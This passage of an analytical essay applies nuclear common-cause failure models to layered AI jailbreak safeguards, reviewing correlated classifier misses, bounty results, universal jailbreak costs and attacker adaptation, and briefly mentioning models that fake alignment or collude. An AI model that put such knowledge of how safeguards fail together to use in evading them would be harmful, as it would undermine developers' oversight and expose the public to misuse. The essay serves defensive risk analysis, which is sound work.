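Among the six weaker safeguards, no pair was distinguishably more correlated than repeated runs of the attack with no safeguard, so the correlations are not strong evidence of shared blind spots. Behavior-level φ for the fifteen pairs ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the attack three times against Vicuna with no safeguard, and the average φ between those runs was 0.62. Five of the fifteen pairs exceeded that average, the highest by 0.026, but the estimates from the three unprotected comparisons differed by as much as 0.094.

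The safeguards did not fail independently, so a company that multiplied their miss rates would be badly wrong about the combined rate. The correlation would have been there even without the safeguards, because every measurement of a safeguard also measures the model behind it, which refuses some harmful requests and answers others whichever safeguard is in place. In a fault tree, the event "the model is willing to answer" would appear under all six branches, so the six measurements are bound to be correlated.

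Most of the association comes from how easily each request succeeds against unprotected Vicuna, which corresponds to input difficulty in the software experiments. When Alotaibi and Ahmed held this success rate constant, the average φ among the fifteen pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounts for 71% of the association. A second statistical method gives 83%. The share was only 34% on Llama-2, which refuses far more, and 48% on Vicuna under a different family of attacks.

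The Llama-2 results also show how easily a test of this kind can mislead. After two runs, the φ between unprotected attacks was 0.50 and no pair of safeguards exceeded it, which seemed to confirm the Vicuna result. A third run lowered the average to 0.30, with estimates ranging from 0.17 to 0.50, and eight pairs of safeguards exceeded that average. The attack succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests, so a few requests with different outcomes between runs could change φ substantially.

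### One prompt in front of every layer

To measure prompt-level co-failure, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 prompts that their attacker produced across all its searches on Vicuna and tested each one against every safeguard. One filter and one probe blocked none of the prompts, and this pair had a φ of exactly 1, which would normally mean that two layers always fail together. Two other safeguards blocked only 7 and 30 prompts, and the guard model blocked 786.

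Four of the seven layers did almost nothing against this attacker, and correlation is the wrong word for that. If a layer misses every attack, multiplying by its 100% miss rate gives the correct joint miss rate whether or not the layers are independent. The β of two such layers is 1, but that already follows from their separate miss rates. In shock-model terms, the attack was close to lethal for four layers, nonlethal for the majority vote, and mostly harmless to the guard model.

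Which safeguards an attack defeats depends heavily on the attack. One simple filter blocked every attempt that applied the same universal attack to each request, but none of the 100 prompts that the attacker had tailored to individual requests. The universal attack also did worse than the tailored prompts against the model alone, succeeding on 32% of attempts. In this case, the results contradict the usual intuition that universality makes an attack more dangerous to a stack of safeguards.

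Alotaibi and Ahmed's second family of attacks succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the first family. The second family used a median of 24 trial prompts per request instead of 720 and, as one would expect with fewer trials, did much worse against the other six safeguards. A developer who had calculated the risk from the first family alone would have underestimated the failure rate of the guard model, the layer that had looked most worth keeping, by a factor of six. A measured correlation that included the guard model would also have been wrong.

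The guard model's φ with each of the other safeguards was between 0.01 and 0.11, mostly because the guard model seldom failed. These low values are therefore weak evidence of independence. A layer that blocks almost everything produces a nearly constant record, which can't correlate strongly with theirs. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that this kind of analysis is informative where defenses are weak but not where they are strong.

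### Attacking the assembled stack

On Vicuna, the attacker succeeded on 2.3% of attempts against all seven safeguards together and 3.0% against the guard model alone. There were too few successes to distinguish these rates, so Alotaibi and Ahmed removed the guard model and attacked the other six together.

| Six safeguards on Vicuna, no guard model | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Multiplying the six separate success rates | 14% |
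| Counting requests that succeeded against every layer separately | 47% |
| Attacking the assembled stack | 57% |
| Strongest of the six layers alone | 65% |

The 14% estimate, which isn't in the study but follows from its figures, is far too low, partly because the multiplication counts the model's own refusals six times. The 47% estimate avoids that error but is still too low. Alotaibi and Ahmed also found that predictions were too low for four pairs of safeguards and for the six-layer stack on Llama-2, where the attack success rate predicted from separate tests was 1.3% and the actual rate was 6.3%.

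They attribute the gap to interactions among layers that separate tests can't detect, but randomness in the attacker's searches probably explains some of it. A randomized search sometimes fails on a request where it could have succeeded, so a method that requires several searches to all succeed will underestimate the attacker's success even if the layers do nothing. At a success rate of 74% and a φ of 0.62, two searches against unprotected Vicuna would both succeed on about 67% of requests. The figures for the two probes are almost the same, since separate tests predicted that the attacker would get past both on 67% of requests, and the attacker got past the assembled pair on 75%.

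Six layers together reduced attack success by only about 7 percentage points more than the best single layer did, and none of the four pairs did better than the stronger layer in the pair. Unprotected Vicuna refused 8% of a set of harmless prompts, while the seven-layer stack refused 83%. Combining the layers' separate refusals would have given 60%. The other refusals were for 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused on its own, because some layers change the text or the generation process that others then act on.

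Yang says the closest earlier measurement to his own is of a seven-layer jailbreak defense, where φ was between 0.30 and 0.75 for all fifteen measurable pairs. That measurement comes from the August version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, which then had a different title and two more authors, so it isn't independent support. According to the revised version, the earlier attacks on different safeguards had shared their random choices, so two safeguards could look alike because the attacker had replayed the same search. In the August version, a direct attack on six assembled layers never succeeded, although the separate tests had predicted a 19% success rate. In the revision, the separate tests predicted too little success instead of too much. I would put more weight on the November figures, which rest on three independent runs, but I don't consider the direction of the error settled, since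 it changed between versions.

### Why the cause of shared failure stays open

Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected the shared model to explain why the safeguards failed together. Their data neither support nor exclude this explanation. Request difficulty accounts for most of the association, but they measured it on the unprotected model, which is the suspected common cause. A request may be easy because the model's training left a gap, in which case difficulty is a measure of the shared weakness. It may also be easy because of how the benchmark's writers phrased it, in which case a different set of questions would give a different correlation.

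The automated grader is another common element. It decided whether each answer was harmful, and it changed its verdict in 4.7% of cases when it judged the same text twice. When one author's own labels replaced the grader's on the disputed answers, the φ between unprotected runs fell only from 0.62 to 0.59, and no pair of safeguards exceeded 0.59. Grading noise is therefore unlikely to explain the main result, though the author who checked the labels was not independent.

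After accounting for difficulty, the remaining correlation among safeguards is small and uncertain, with an average φ of 0.17. It is largest between the two probes, which use the same network and were trained on the same examples, as a coupling factor would predict. But one of those probes was better at distinguishing two harmless collections of text than at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones, so part of the correlation may come from a shared sensitivity to topic. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest a useful test, which is to change the model while keeping the safeguards fixed. If the model is responsible for the remaining correlation, training it to refuse more robustly should lower the correlation among the unchanged safeguards.

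### Judges, rules and an implied beta factor

Yang's study is closer to a nuclear risk analysis, because every layer receives the same fixed list of demands. The list has 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of which a safeguard should block. The layers include a set of pattern-matching rules and three judges built on Claude models of different sizes, Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The figures below count an action as stopped if the safeguard blocked it or referred it to a person.

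| Pair of layers | First misses | Second misses | Product rule | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% | 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 10.5% | 17.0% | 1.8% | 7.7% |
| Opus and Sonnet | 10.5% | 17.0% | 1.8% | 8.8% |
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% | 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Rules and Haiku | 13.4% | 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Rules and Sonnet | 13.4% | 17.0% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

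Opus missed 59 dangerous actions. Haiku catches about 89% of dangerous actions overall but caught only 30 of those 59 (51%). The rules catch about 87% overall and caught 52 of the 59 (88%), so they did about as well on the actions Opus missed as on dangerous actions in general. Adding Sonnet as a third judge helped very little, because it missed 26 of the 29 actions that both Opus and Haiku missed.

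Because Haiku and Opus have the same miss rate, the beta-factor formula applies to them directly. Setting βQ + ((1 − β)Q)² equal to their joint miss rate of 5.2%, with Q at 10.5%, gives a β of about 0.46. The raw overlap, 29 out of 59, is slightly higher at 0.49 because it includes misses that would have coincided by chance. With only 59 misses, the plausible range for β is roughly 0.3 to 0.6. The rules' misses overlap with Opus's no more than chance would produce, so the implied β for that pair is zero.

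The nuclear prior for an average pair of components corresponds to a β of about 4%, so the judges' figure is more than ten times as high. It also exceeds the roughly 36% for failures from extreme environmental stress, such as debris in a water intake. The comparison is rough because the nuclear parameter covers only the dependencies that analysts haven't modeled separately. Yang estimated that an action's difficulty explains between 32% and 54% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on which other layers he used to score difficulty. If that held for Haiku and Opus, removing the share due to difficulty would lower their β to between 20% and 30%. Yang considers the true share impossible to determine from these data, so that range only illustrates how much β depends on which dependencies it includes.

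These results also depend on the test actions. Adding easy cases, which no judge would miss, would lower every miss rate but leave β unchanged, while a list dominated by hard cases could push β toward 1. Yang ran most of the same layers on a set of risky code snippets from another research team, and every layer missed most of them. On this set the rules were no longer close to independent of the judges, and their joint misses were about halfway between what independence and complete overlap would give.

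Even on the original list, Yang does not claim that the rules and the judges are independent. His preset standard was that the odds of one layer missing an action should change by less than a factor of two depending on whether the other had missed it. No rule pair met this standard after correction for multiple tests, though most had samples too small to meet it even if the layers were perfectly independent. The rules also missed 53% of the actions involving cloud services and identity systems, which the default set doesn't cover. Even if the rules were independent of the judges, they would let through about half of the judges' misses on those actions.

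Two of Yang's findings cast doubt on using a single β in a risk model. First, the results depended on the scoring rule. An OpenAI judge often referred actions to a person, and its miss rate was 1.4% if referrals counted as catches but 9.8% if they counted as misses. Five conclusions reversed between the two rules. Second, the models used as safeguard layers changed during the study. In 50 of 112 batches, a different version of Opus from the one requested answered, mostly without any notice. In a later run with fixed versions, Sonnet missed 21 dangerous actions instead of 95. The correlations among judges were much steadier than the miss rates, with φ between about 0.33 and 0.60 in both runs when referrals counted as misses. This is some reason to think that the overlap in misses comes from the type of layer rather than from one release of one model.

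### Shared weaknesses in alignment techniques

Dung and Mai consider an earlier stage, the techniques that developers use to make a model behave well. They judge by argument whether each of seven techniques is vulnerable to each of seven conditions that might make it fail. The conditions include sudden jumps in capability, a model that learns early in training to pretend to share its developers' goals, collusion between AI systems, and good behavior in training that doesn't carry over to new situations.

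Three techniques in or near current practice have almost the same vulnerabilities: training on human ratings of a model's answers, training on ratings from another AI, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The latter two are vulnerable to the same six of seven conditions, and human ratings to five of those six. All three depend on the same training process and assume that judging an answer is easier than producing it. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity directly, share only one vulnerability: both could fail if good behavior in training didn't generalize. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining these two, since their weaknesses are mostly different.

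The analysis is presented as exploratory and contains no measurements. A shared condition is closer to a coupling factor than to a β. Estimating a β would require the probability that the condition occurs and the probability that each technique fails when it does, and nobody has either. Counting shared conditions can also mislead, because two techniques that share five improbable weaknesses may be a safer pair than two that share a single likely one. Generalization, the weakness common to debate and representation engineering, affects six of the seven techniques. Some of the judgments are also inconsistent. In the paper's summary table, iterated amplification is marked as not prone to deception or collusion, but in the text it is described as possibly prone to both.

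### From one developer's model to another's

If attacks found on one company's model tend to work on others, the coupling extends beyond any single company's fault tree. Yang's data address part of this question. He expresses the joint miss rate of two layers as a number of equivalent independent layers, by dividing its logarithm by the average logarithm of their separate miss rates. Two independent layers score 2. With referrals counted as misses, pairs of Claude judges scored 1.22 to 1.32, and a judge from OpenAI paired with one from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 1.26. Using judges from different companies therefore recovered almost none of the lost independence. Yang also cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who found that language models from different companies agreed in most cases that both got wrong.

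Those are shared mistakes on fixed questions, not attacks that transfer between models. More direct evidence comes from the tests by Timm and colleagues, in which some techniques worked on many companies' models while the success of others varied, and from the Italian technique, which worked on 31 systems. Both support treating different developers' models as coupled. A risk analyst would also want to know how likely an attack is to work on a second developer's model given that it works on the first, compared with how often similar attacks succeed on the second model overall. Neither source provides that comparison.

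Alotaibi and Ahmed's results on safeguards show why that comparison matters. Leaving the guard model aside, prompts that their attacker found against one safeguard succeeded 70% of the time behind the others, compared with 72% behind the safeguard they were made for. Most of those safeguards let nearly everything through, so the prompts had little defense to overcome, and a tester could mistake the similar rates for excellent transfer. Behind the guard model, which did block prompts, those made for other safeguards succeeded at most 2% of the time.

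Transfer between companies affects the risk calculation differently from transfer between layers. One company's model doesn't back up another's, and a person refused by one can try the next, so the models sit under an OR gate, like the copies discussed earlier. Transfer therefore makes a single technique less likely to work on at least one model than if the models failed independently. It becomes dangerous when somebody can develop an attack on the weaker model, where failed attempts have few consequences and may go unnoticed, and then use it on the stronger one.

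## Whether an attacker's choices can be given a probability

In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the same guard model failed about six times as often against one family of attacks as against another. Measuring how safeguards fail together requires a set of attacks, and once a system is in public use, attackers choose that set. Some security specialists doubt that the methods of reliability engineering apply to attacks at all.

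### The argument against common-cause parameters

Shostack + Friends Blog's *Reliability and Security* relays a short version from the security researcher Crispin Cowan. In his view, redundancy can deal with random faults, but security flaws need different protections because attackers induce them. Applied to common-cause parameters, the argument runs:

1. A parameter such as β summarizes past failures, and it predicts future ones only if causes keep arriving at about the same rate and in about the same mix.
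2. An attacker picks the input, whereas a pump gets whatever conditions happen to arise.
3. Attackers repeat a successful attack, and share it, until someone fixes the weakness.
4. Attackers study the defense and change what they do in response.
5. So a β measured on past attacks doesn't predict how often the layers will fail together in the future.

The premise about stable rates is a fair description of nuclear practice, though nuclear rates drift too. Even if the other premises are all true, β might still be useful if attackers as a group behaved regularly enough. Forecasters often predict the behavior of large groups well, and Littlewood and Strigini give elections and buying habits as examples. The argument therefore depends on how badly attackers' choices distort the measurements.

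### Picking the attack instead of drawing it

In the earlier invented example, 90% of attacks are routine, 10% are novel, and layers A and B together miss 5.8% of all attacks. An attacker who notices that novel attacks work better and uses only those gets past both layers 56% of the time, nearly ten times the rate the company measured. If the attacker makes two attempts that succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success is 81%.

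For this attacker, the correlation between the layers has also disappeared. The example assumes that A and B miss novel attacks independently, so the product rule correctly gives the probability that both miss as 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The covariance that the company measured came from mixing easy attacks with hard ones, and this attacker uses only hard ones. The layers' own miss rates have changed, rising from 12.5% to 80% for A and from 11.5% to 70% for B, so raising β to allow for hostile users would adjust the wrong number here. In the earlier example with shocks, a larger share of universal attacks raised β, so β can move in either direction when attackers change what they use.

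If attackers can choose their attacks, a designer should care less about the average over all attacks and more about the kind that succeeds most often. This can change how much better one design seems than another. Layer C, from the same example, is worse than B on routine attacks but much better on novel ones.

| Both layers miss | Original mix | Only routine attacks | Only novel attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
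| A and B | 5.8% | 0.25% | 56% |
| A and C | 1.7% | 1% | 8% |

In the worst case, A and C let through a seventh as many attacks as A and B. This gap is wider than on the original mix, and the company can make the comparison without guessing how common novel attacks will be.

The worst case becomes less helpful as the analyst pushes it further. The figure for "novel attacks" is still an average over many prompts. An attacker who could pick the single best prompt would presumably succeed against any current system, since AISI's testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined. By that standard, every set of safeguards has a miss rate of about 100%, and the analyst can't tell good safeguards from bad ones. Real attackers fall somewhere between choosing prompts at random and choosing perfectly, because they don't know beforehand which prompt will work and have to spend time or money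 finding out.

Timm and colleagues built 1,000 attacks by combining known techniques at random, and had one experienced tester build another 500 from the same techniques. Against xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks (6.3%) were universal in at least one domain, compared with 385 of the tester's (77%). Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 18 (1.8%) and 231 (46%). The tester's attacks were about 12 times as likely as the random ones to be universal against Grok, and about 26 times as likely against Gemini.

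The two methods nevertheless agreed closely about where the models were weak. Across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains, the success rates of random and chosen attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93. A developer who had tested only with random attacks would have badly underestimated the danger but known which domains to work on first. The agreement may partly result from the study's design, because the tester used the same techniques as the random attacks and could hardly expose a weakness that none of them touched.

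### The mechanism and the process

Littlewood and Strigini reply to this argument by comparing it with an older dispute about software. Critics used to say that software failures were "systematic" and therefore had no probabilities. A program that fails on a certain input will fail on it every time until somebody fixes the fault, but nobody knows which inputs the next flight or day will bring, or which faults remain in the program, so its failures in use are unpredictable. "Systematic" describes how a fault causes a failure, while the probabilities apply to the process by which failures occur over time.

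Littlewood and Strigini argue that deliberate attacks can also be given probabilities. The attacker means to break in but has incomplete knowledge of the system. The owner may know the system well but doesn't know what attackers will try or when one of them will succeed. To the owner, new kinds of intrusion therefore arrive as a random process. The average time to the first successful one is a simple measure of security, much as the average time to failure is a measure of a pump's reliability. Because the important events may happen only once, Littlewood and Strigini treat these probabilities as degrees of belief, which don't require a long series of similar trials.

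This is a good answer to anyone who thinks deliberate acts can't have probabilities. A classifier that always gives the same text the same score will fail every time on a jailbreak that has worked once, but the company still doesn't know whether anyone will find that jailbreak this month. It is a weaker answer to the claim that attackers choose their inputs. It shows that the company can have a probability distribution over next month's attacks, but not that last year's attacks are a good guide to that distribution. Someone can coherently believe that 10% of attacks will be novel and still be wrong by a factor of ten. Littlewood and Strigini describe the attack population as "under the control of attackers", and they expect estimates to rely heavily on expert judgment.

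They also think some attackers are far more predictable than others. Vandalism by large crowds produces plenty of data, but they consider statistical extrapolation close to impossible for one-off attacks by hostile governments. Universal jailbreaks resemble both cases, because many people search for them but very few would use one to build a weapon. It may be possible to forecast how often someone finds a jailbreak, but not the use that would matter most.

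Littlewood and Strigini say that even in hardware reliability, predictions are often educated guesses, and the useful results are comparisons that hold across a wide range of values. For example, layers A and C outperform layers A and B unless novel attacks are very rare, so a company can choose between the pairs without knowing the exact share of novel attacks. But it can't use the same reasoning to promise a regulator that the combined miss rate is below one in a thousand.

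### Counting an attack that people reuse

Littlewood and Strigini concede that the intrusion process changes once a hole is first discovered, because intruders may exploit it intensively until someone closes it. They therefore limit their claim to novel intrusions.

The concession matters for β because the estimate depends on what the analyst counts. In an invented example, 100 different attacks have each gotten past layer A once but been stopped by layer B, and one more attack beats both layers. If the company blocks that attack after 10 uses, the layers share 10 of A's 110 misses, or 9%. If the company blocks it only after 1,000 uses, they share 1,000 of 1,100 misses, or 91%. The layers are identical in both cases, so the estimates differ only because of how quickly the company blocked the attack.

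Counting discoveries instead of uses solves this problem. The shared attack then counts once in 101, however many people used it, just as the alpha-factor model counts a shared failure as one event. The number of uses still determines the harm, so an analyst must separately estimate how quickly people share a technique and how quickly the company responds.

Attackers also reuse a technique within a single operation. OpenAI says in its system card for the GPT-5.6 models that it concentrates on universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity because a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. It argues that if each exchange needed its own jailbreak, the attacker would get worse results and the cost would rise exponentially.

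If an attacker can retry each refused step, the average number of attempts needed rises in proportion to the number of steps. Suppose an operation has 50 steps and each attempt at a step succeeds 75% of the time (invented figures). The chance of getting through all 50 without a refusal is less than one in a million, but an attacker who tries again after each refusal needs only about 67 attempts on average. The number of attempts rises exponentially only if a refusal sends the attacker back to the start, as it might if the AI company closed the account.

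### Attackers who respond to the defense

Littlewood and Strigini suggest that when owners fix each hole as it is found, the sequence of discoveries will resemble "reliability growth" in software, where failures become rarer as programmers remove faults. Models of reliability growth generally assume that users keep using the program in much the same way after each fix, but a fix gives attackers a reason to try something else. Littlewood and Strigini's reply is weakest on this point, because they offer no model in which the attack profile depends on the defense.

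Anthropic and the testers attacking its classifiers have both adapted. Cunningham and colleagues report that testers found two new classes of attack that evaded the company's earlier system, which judged prompts and answers separately. After Anthropic switched to its exchange classifier, testers found serious vulnerabilities at about half the previous rate. A β estimated for the earlier system would then have described layers that no longer existed and attacks that testers had good reason to abandon.

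Fixing one weakness also doesn't make the rest of the system safer. Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons when their experienced tester attacked Grok 4.3, but none when they tried the same attacks on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the newer model had at least as many universal jailbreaks as the older one.

An attacker who adapts may get worse answers from the model. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions under normal conditions, but 49% and 32% when it had to answer in the ways that two of the evasive attacks required. With that much loss of accuracy, the model would also give worse help with a weapon. But Timm and colleagues cite newer research finding that this loss disappears as models become more capable, so a risk analyst shouldn't count on it.

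### How much effort a universal jailbreak takes

If the frequency of attacks is too unstable to use, the effort needed to find one might be a better measure. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with the internet's 13 root name servers, which computers consult to find addresses and any one of which could in principle do the job alone. Accidental fires at all 13 sites would be close to independent events, so the redundancy is almost perfect against them. The value of the 12 spare servers against an attacker depends on the easiest way in. Guessing a separate password for each server would take about 13 times the effort of attacking one, but using a flaw that opened all of them would take hardly more effort than breaking into one.

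Cunningham and colleagues provide the most detailed data on the effort needed to break AI safeguards. Anthropic paid outside testers up to $35,000 to get past its classifiers and extract answers to eight questions about weapons. The table gives the results for four successive systems. "High-risk vulnerability" is used as defined earlier, and a universal jailbreak here is one that gets at least half the detail an unprotected model would give on all eight questions.

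| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Production system with an activation probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four universal jailbreaks against the oldest system and 100 hours on the one against the exchange classifier. These figures look like rates, and the trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. If the production system had been no better than the oldest one, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and testers would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The test conditions also differed, because Anthropic changed the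 rewards and replaced four of the eight questions between the earlier and later tests.

An average over successful searches can't be used as a discovery rate because it leaves out everyone who searched and found nothing. The person who found the one vulnerability in the production system reported spending 30 hours on it, but testers as a group spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking that system, almost 60 times as many.

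Skilled testers working for a government can be much quicker. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports that AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak of the model's safeguards against cyberattacks. The jailbreak obtained forbidden material for every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model took a series of actions. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but AISI could not check whether the final ones worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. According to OpenAI, the final safeguards blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that its other outside testers had found and it had verified.

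The six-hour and 1,736-hour figures aren't comparable, because they come from different models, subjects and testers, and AISI's figure covers a successful search. To compare rates across companies, analysts would need a shared definition of success and a record of the failed searches. The industry has started to define success. Kumari's *Explained* describes a first framework from the Frontier Model Forum for rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. The Forum's members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

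Timm and colleagues estimate effort in dollars. They imagine an attacker who tries each candidate attack on eight harmful requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and tests the remaining candidates on about 100 requests to confirm they are reliable. The cost depends on the price of each attempt, the number of candidates the attacker has to try, and how much testing each one needs. They also discount near-duplicates, so ten variations on one idea count for less than ten separate weaknesses.

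On this estimate, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 per domain for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, except in biology, where neither model yielded one. An attacker who skipped the quick screening and tested every candidate in full would pay roughly five to eleven times as much. These costs depend on how efficiently the attacker tests candidates and on whether they have tools like FAR.AI's. The models ranked in the same order under every assumption Timm and colleagues tried.

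### What a search that finds nothing shows

Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and participants in Anthropic's bounty found none for its two newest systems. Such results can only put an upper bound on the true success rate, which a standard statistical rule sets at about 3/n, with 95% confidence, when n independent trials all fail.

In Anthropic's production system, 1,736 hours of searching found no universal jailbreak, which suggests a discovery rate below one per 580 hours. That would be reassuring if only a few people were looking, but if the public spent 10,000 hours a week searching (an invented figure), the same limit would allow up to 17 discoveries a week. For the leaderboard, 1,000 random attacks all failed, so up to about 0.3% of such attacks could still work. The techniques combine into more than 100 million distinct attacks, so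 as many as 300,000 of them could be universal jailbreaks.

On the leaderboard, Timm and colleagues are 95% confident that a universal jailbreak for one of the resistant models, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200 to find in any one domain. They give the same figure for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology. That suggests the figure mainly reflects how much testing they did, so it can't be used to rank the models that reached it.

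These limits also assume that future attackers will search the same way the testers did. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out methods that adapt an attack to the target's responses, which they describe as powerful but often more complex and expensive. The $14,200 therefore applies to someone working through a fixed list, and an adaptive attacker could pay less or more. The study's automated grader also missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks that people identified in a validation sample, although this alone is unlikely to have hidden a reliable attack on the two strongest models.

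Anthropic's two-stage system shows how much results can depend on who is searching for jailbreaks. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak, which by the same rule suggests fewer than one per 190,000 attempts. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the system, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. The statistical limit was correct for the people and methods in the bounty but gave little information about better-equipped attackers.

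GPT-5.5 is a similar case. AISI found a universal jailbreak for it in six hours. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, and Timm and colleagues later found none with either random or chosen attacks. Their result might mean that the repairs worked, or that a fixed list of attacks is a weaker test than a team of experts. Having the same experts attack the final version would settle the question, but nobody has published such a test. The security vendor Penligent, summarizing the system card for GPT-5.6, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before that model's release, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the ones it received, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

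A search that finds no successful attack is useful evidence about attackers with few resources. The same attacks that broke Grok 4.5 for a few hundred dollars failed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and somebody who copies techniques from the internet will probably fail too. But the result doesn't give an estimate of β, because a test of the whole system doesn't record which layers missed each attack. One excellent layer could have stopped everything while the others missed the same attacks, as the guard model almost did in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, or several mediocre layers could each have stopped attacks that others missed. An attack that got past the best layer would be much more likely to succeed against the first system than the second.

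People who take part in a paid search for jailbreaks are not a random sample of attackers. Someone who could sell a universal jailbreak for more than $35,000, or who wanted to use it, had little reason to give it to Anthropic, and a government that found one would presumably keep it secret.

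## Three ways to put a universal attack into a risk model

A company that can't estimate β from a paid search still has to decide whether to buy another classifier, hire people to fix jailbreaks faster, or restrict who can use its model. To inform that decision, analysts can give a universal attack a discovery rate and a repair time, add it to the fault tree as a cause with its own effect on each layer, or assume it exists and ask what would still prevent the harm.

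### A shock that lasts until someone repairs it

The lethal shocks in the earlier models are instantaneous, but a universal jailbreak works from the day somebody finds it until the company fixes the weakness. The risk therefore depends on the fraction of time when at least one such jailbreak works.

Suppose that somebody finds a new universal attack 200 days after the last repair, on average, and that the company takes 5 days to fix it. (Both figures are invented, as are the miss rates that follow.) An attack is then live for 5 days in every 205, or 2.4% of the time. Reliability engineers use the same formula for the share of time that a pump is out of service. Suppose also that three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests, independently, while no universal attack is live, and that they miss everything while one is. Their average joint miss rate is

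0.024 × 1 + 0.976 × 0.001 ≈ 0.025,

which is 25 times the 0.001 that the product rule gives.

A β of about 0.2 reproduces this average. With the live periods included, each layer misses 12.2% of requests, and a fifth of those misses happen while an attack is live. The beta-factor formula gives 0.2 × 0.122 + (0.8 × 0.122)³, which is again about 0.025.

The β is misleading for other purposes because it spreads the periods when a universal attack is live evenly over all requests. Suppose an attacker makes 20 requests in one day. If each had an independent 2.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 40% of the time. In the example, the figure is about 4%, because on most days no universal attack is live and each request has only a 0.1% chance. For an operation that needs 50 harmful answers in a row, the β instead understates the risk. Independent 2.5% chances would practically never produce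 50 successes in a row, but an attacker who starts while a universal attack is live gets all 50.

An attacker who can wait does far better than the average. If discoveries arrive at a constant rate, there is an 84% chance that someone finds a universal attack within a year of the last repair. For five days after the discovery, none of the three layers stops anyone who has the attack.

A faster response also lowers β, as in the earlier example of a reused attack. If the company fixed each attack in one day, β would fall from 0.2 to about 0.05. Halving the repair time has the same effect on the average as doubling the time to discovery. But faster repair doesn't reduce the number of live periods, and even a short one is long enough for an attacker who needs only an afternoon.

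The live share is hard to measure because an attack is live as soon as somebody finds it, and the finder may keep it secret from the company. If the finder keeps quiet for 60 days before the five days of repair begin, an attack is live 25% of the time. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that everyone who makes a harmful request has the live attack. If only a tenth of them do, the average joint miss rate in the original example is 0.3%, though that tenth still succeeds every time.

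The discovery rate is uncertain even if no one hides the attacks they find. A company that had seen three universal attacks in 600 days, not counting days when one was already live, would estimate one per 200 such days. But the usual 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so an attack could be live from 0.5% to 7% of the time, even if the same kinds of people keep searching.

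### Drawing the attack as a cause

An analyst can instead put "a universal attack is live" into the fault tree as a separate event that affects every layer that reads the prompt. This lets the analyst model other layers as unaffected. Suppose the company adds an account check that looks at a customer's identity and history but not the prompt, and the check misses 20% of harmful requests whether or not an attack is live.

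| Safeguards | No attack live | Attack live | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers that read the prompt | 0.1% | 100% | 2.5% |
| The same, plus a fourth prompt-reading layer that misses 10% | 0.01% | 100% | 2.4% |
| The same three, plus the account check | 0.02% | 20% | 0.5% |

The account check misses twice as many requests as the extra classifier, but it cuts the average failure probability to a fifth. When a universal attack is live, it cuts the failure probability from 100% to 20%. An analyst who put all four layers in one common-cause group with a β of 0.2 would have predicted almost no benefit from the account check.

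The 20% miss rate is the least trustworthy number here, because people who go to the trouble of obtaining a universal attack may also prepare accounts with a clean history. If the check missed 60% of them, the average would be 1.5%. The result also depends on whether the check judges accounts or individual requests. If it judges accounts, one attacker in five gets all their requests through. If it decides afresh on each request and nobody closes the account, every attacker gets through after about five tries.

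Nuclear analysts want to include causes in their models so that they can learn more from a failure. *Common-Cause Failure Treatment in Event Assessment* (Kelly, Shen and colleagues, 2010) points out that an alpha factor combines failures from all causes. An analyst therefore can't use it to estimate how likely a second generator is to fail when poor maintenance has disabled the first. Researchers have proposed several remedies.

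The causal alpha-factor method sorts each recorded failure into one of five groups of causes (component, design, environment, human and other) and estimates alpha factors for each group. It needs a cause for every failure, including those that affected only one part, and Wishart and colleagues show how hard it can be to assign one. In one example, a pump fails in a humid room after a steam leak because maintenance staff had not sealed its control cabinet. The humidity, the leak and the unsealed cabinet could each reasonably be recorded as the cause, but the database accepts only one. Jailbreaks would raise the same difficulty, because it is unclear whether the cause is the prompt or the weakness it exploits.

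Missing data on causes also biases the results. The American records attribute about 438 single failures but only two shared failures to unknown causes, which makes unknown causes look very unlikely to produce shared failures. Wishart and colleagues think the difference probably comes from how analysts code the events. A company that investigated only the jailbreaks that got past every layer would bias its data in the same way.

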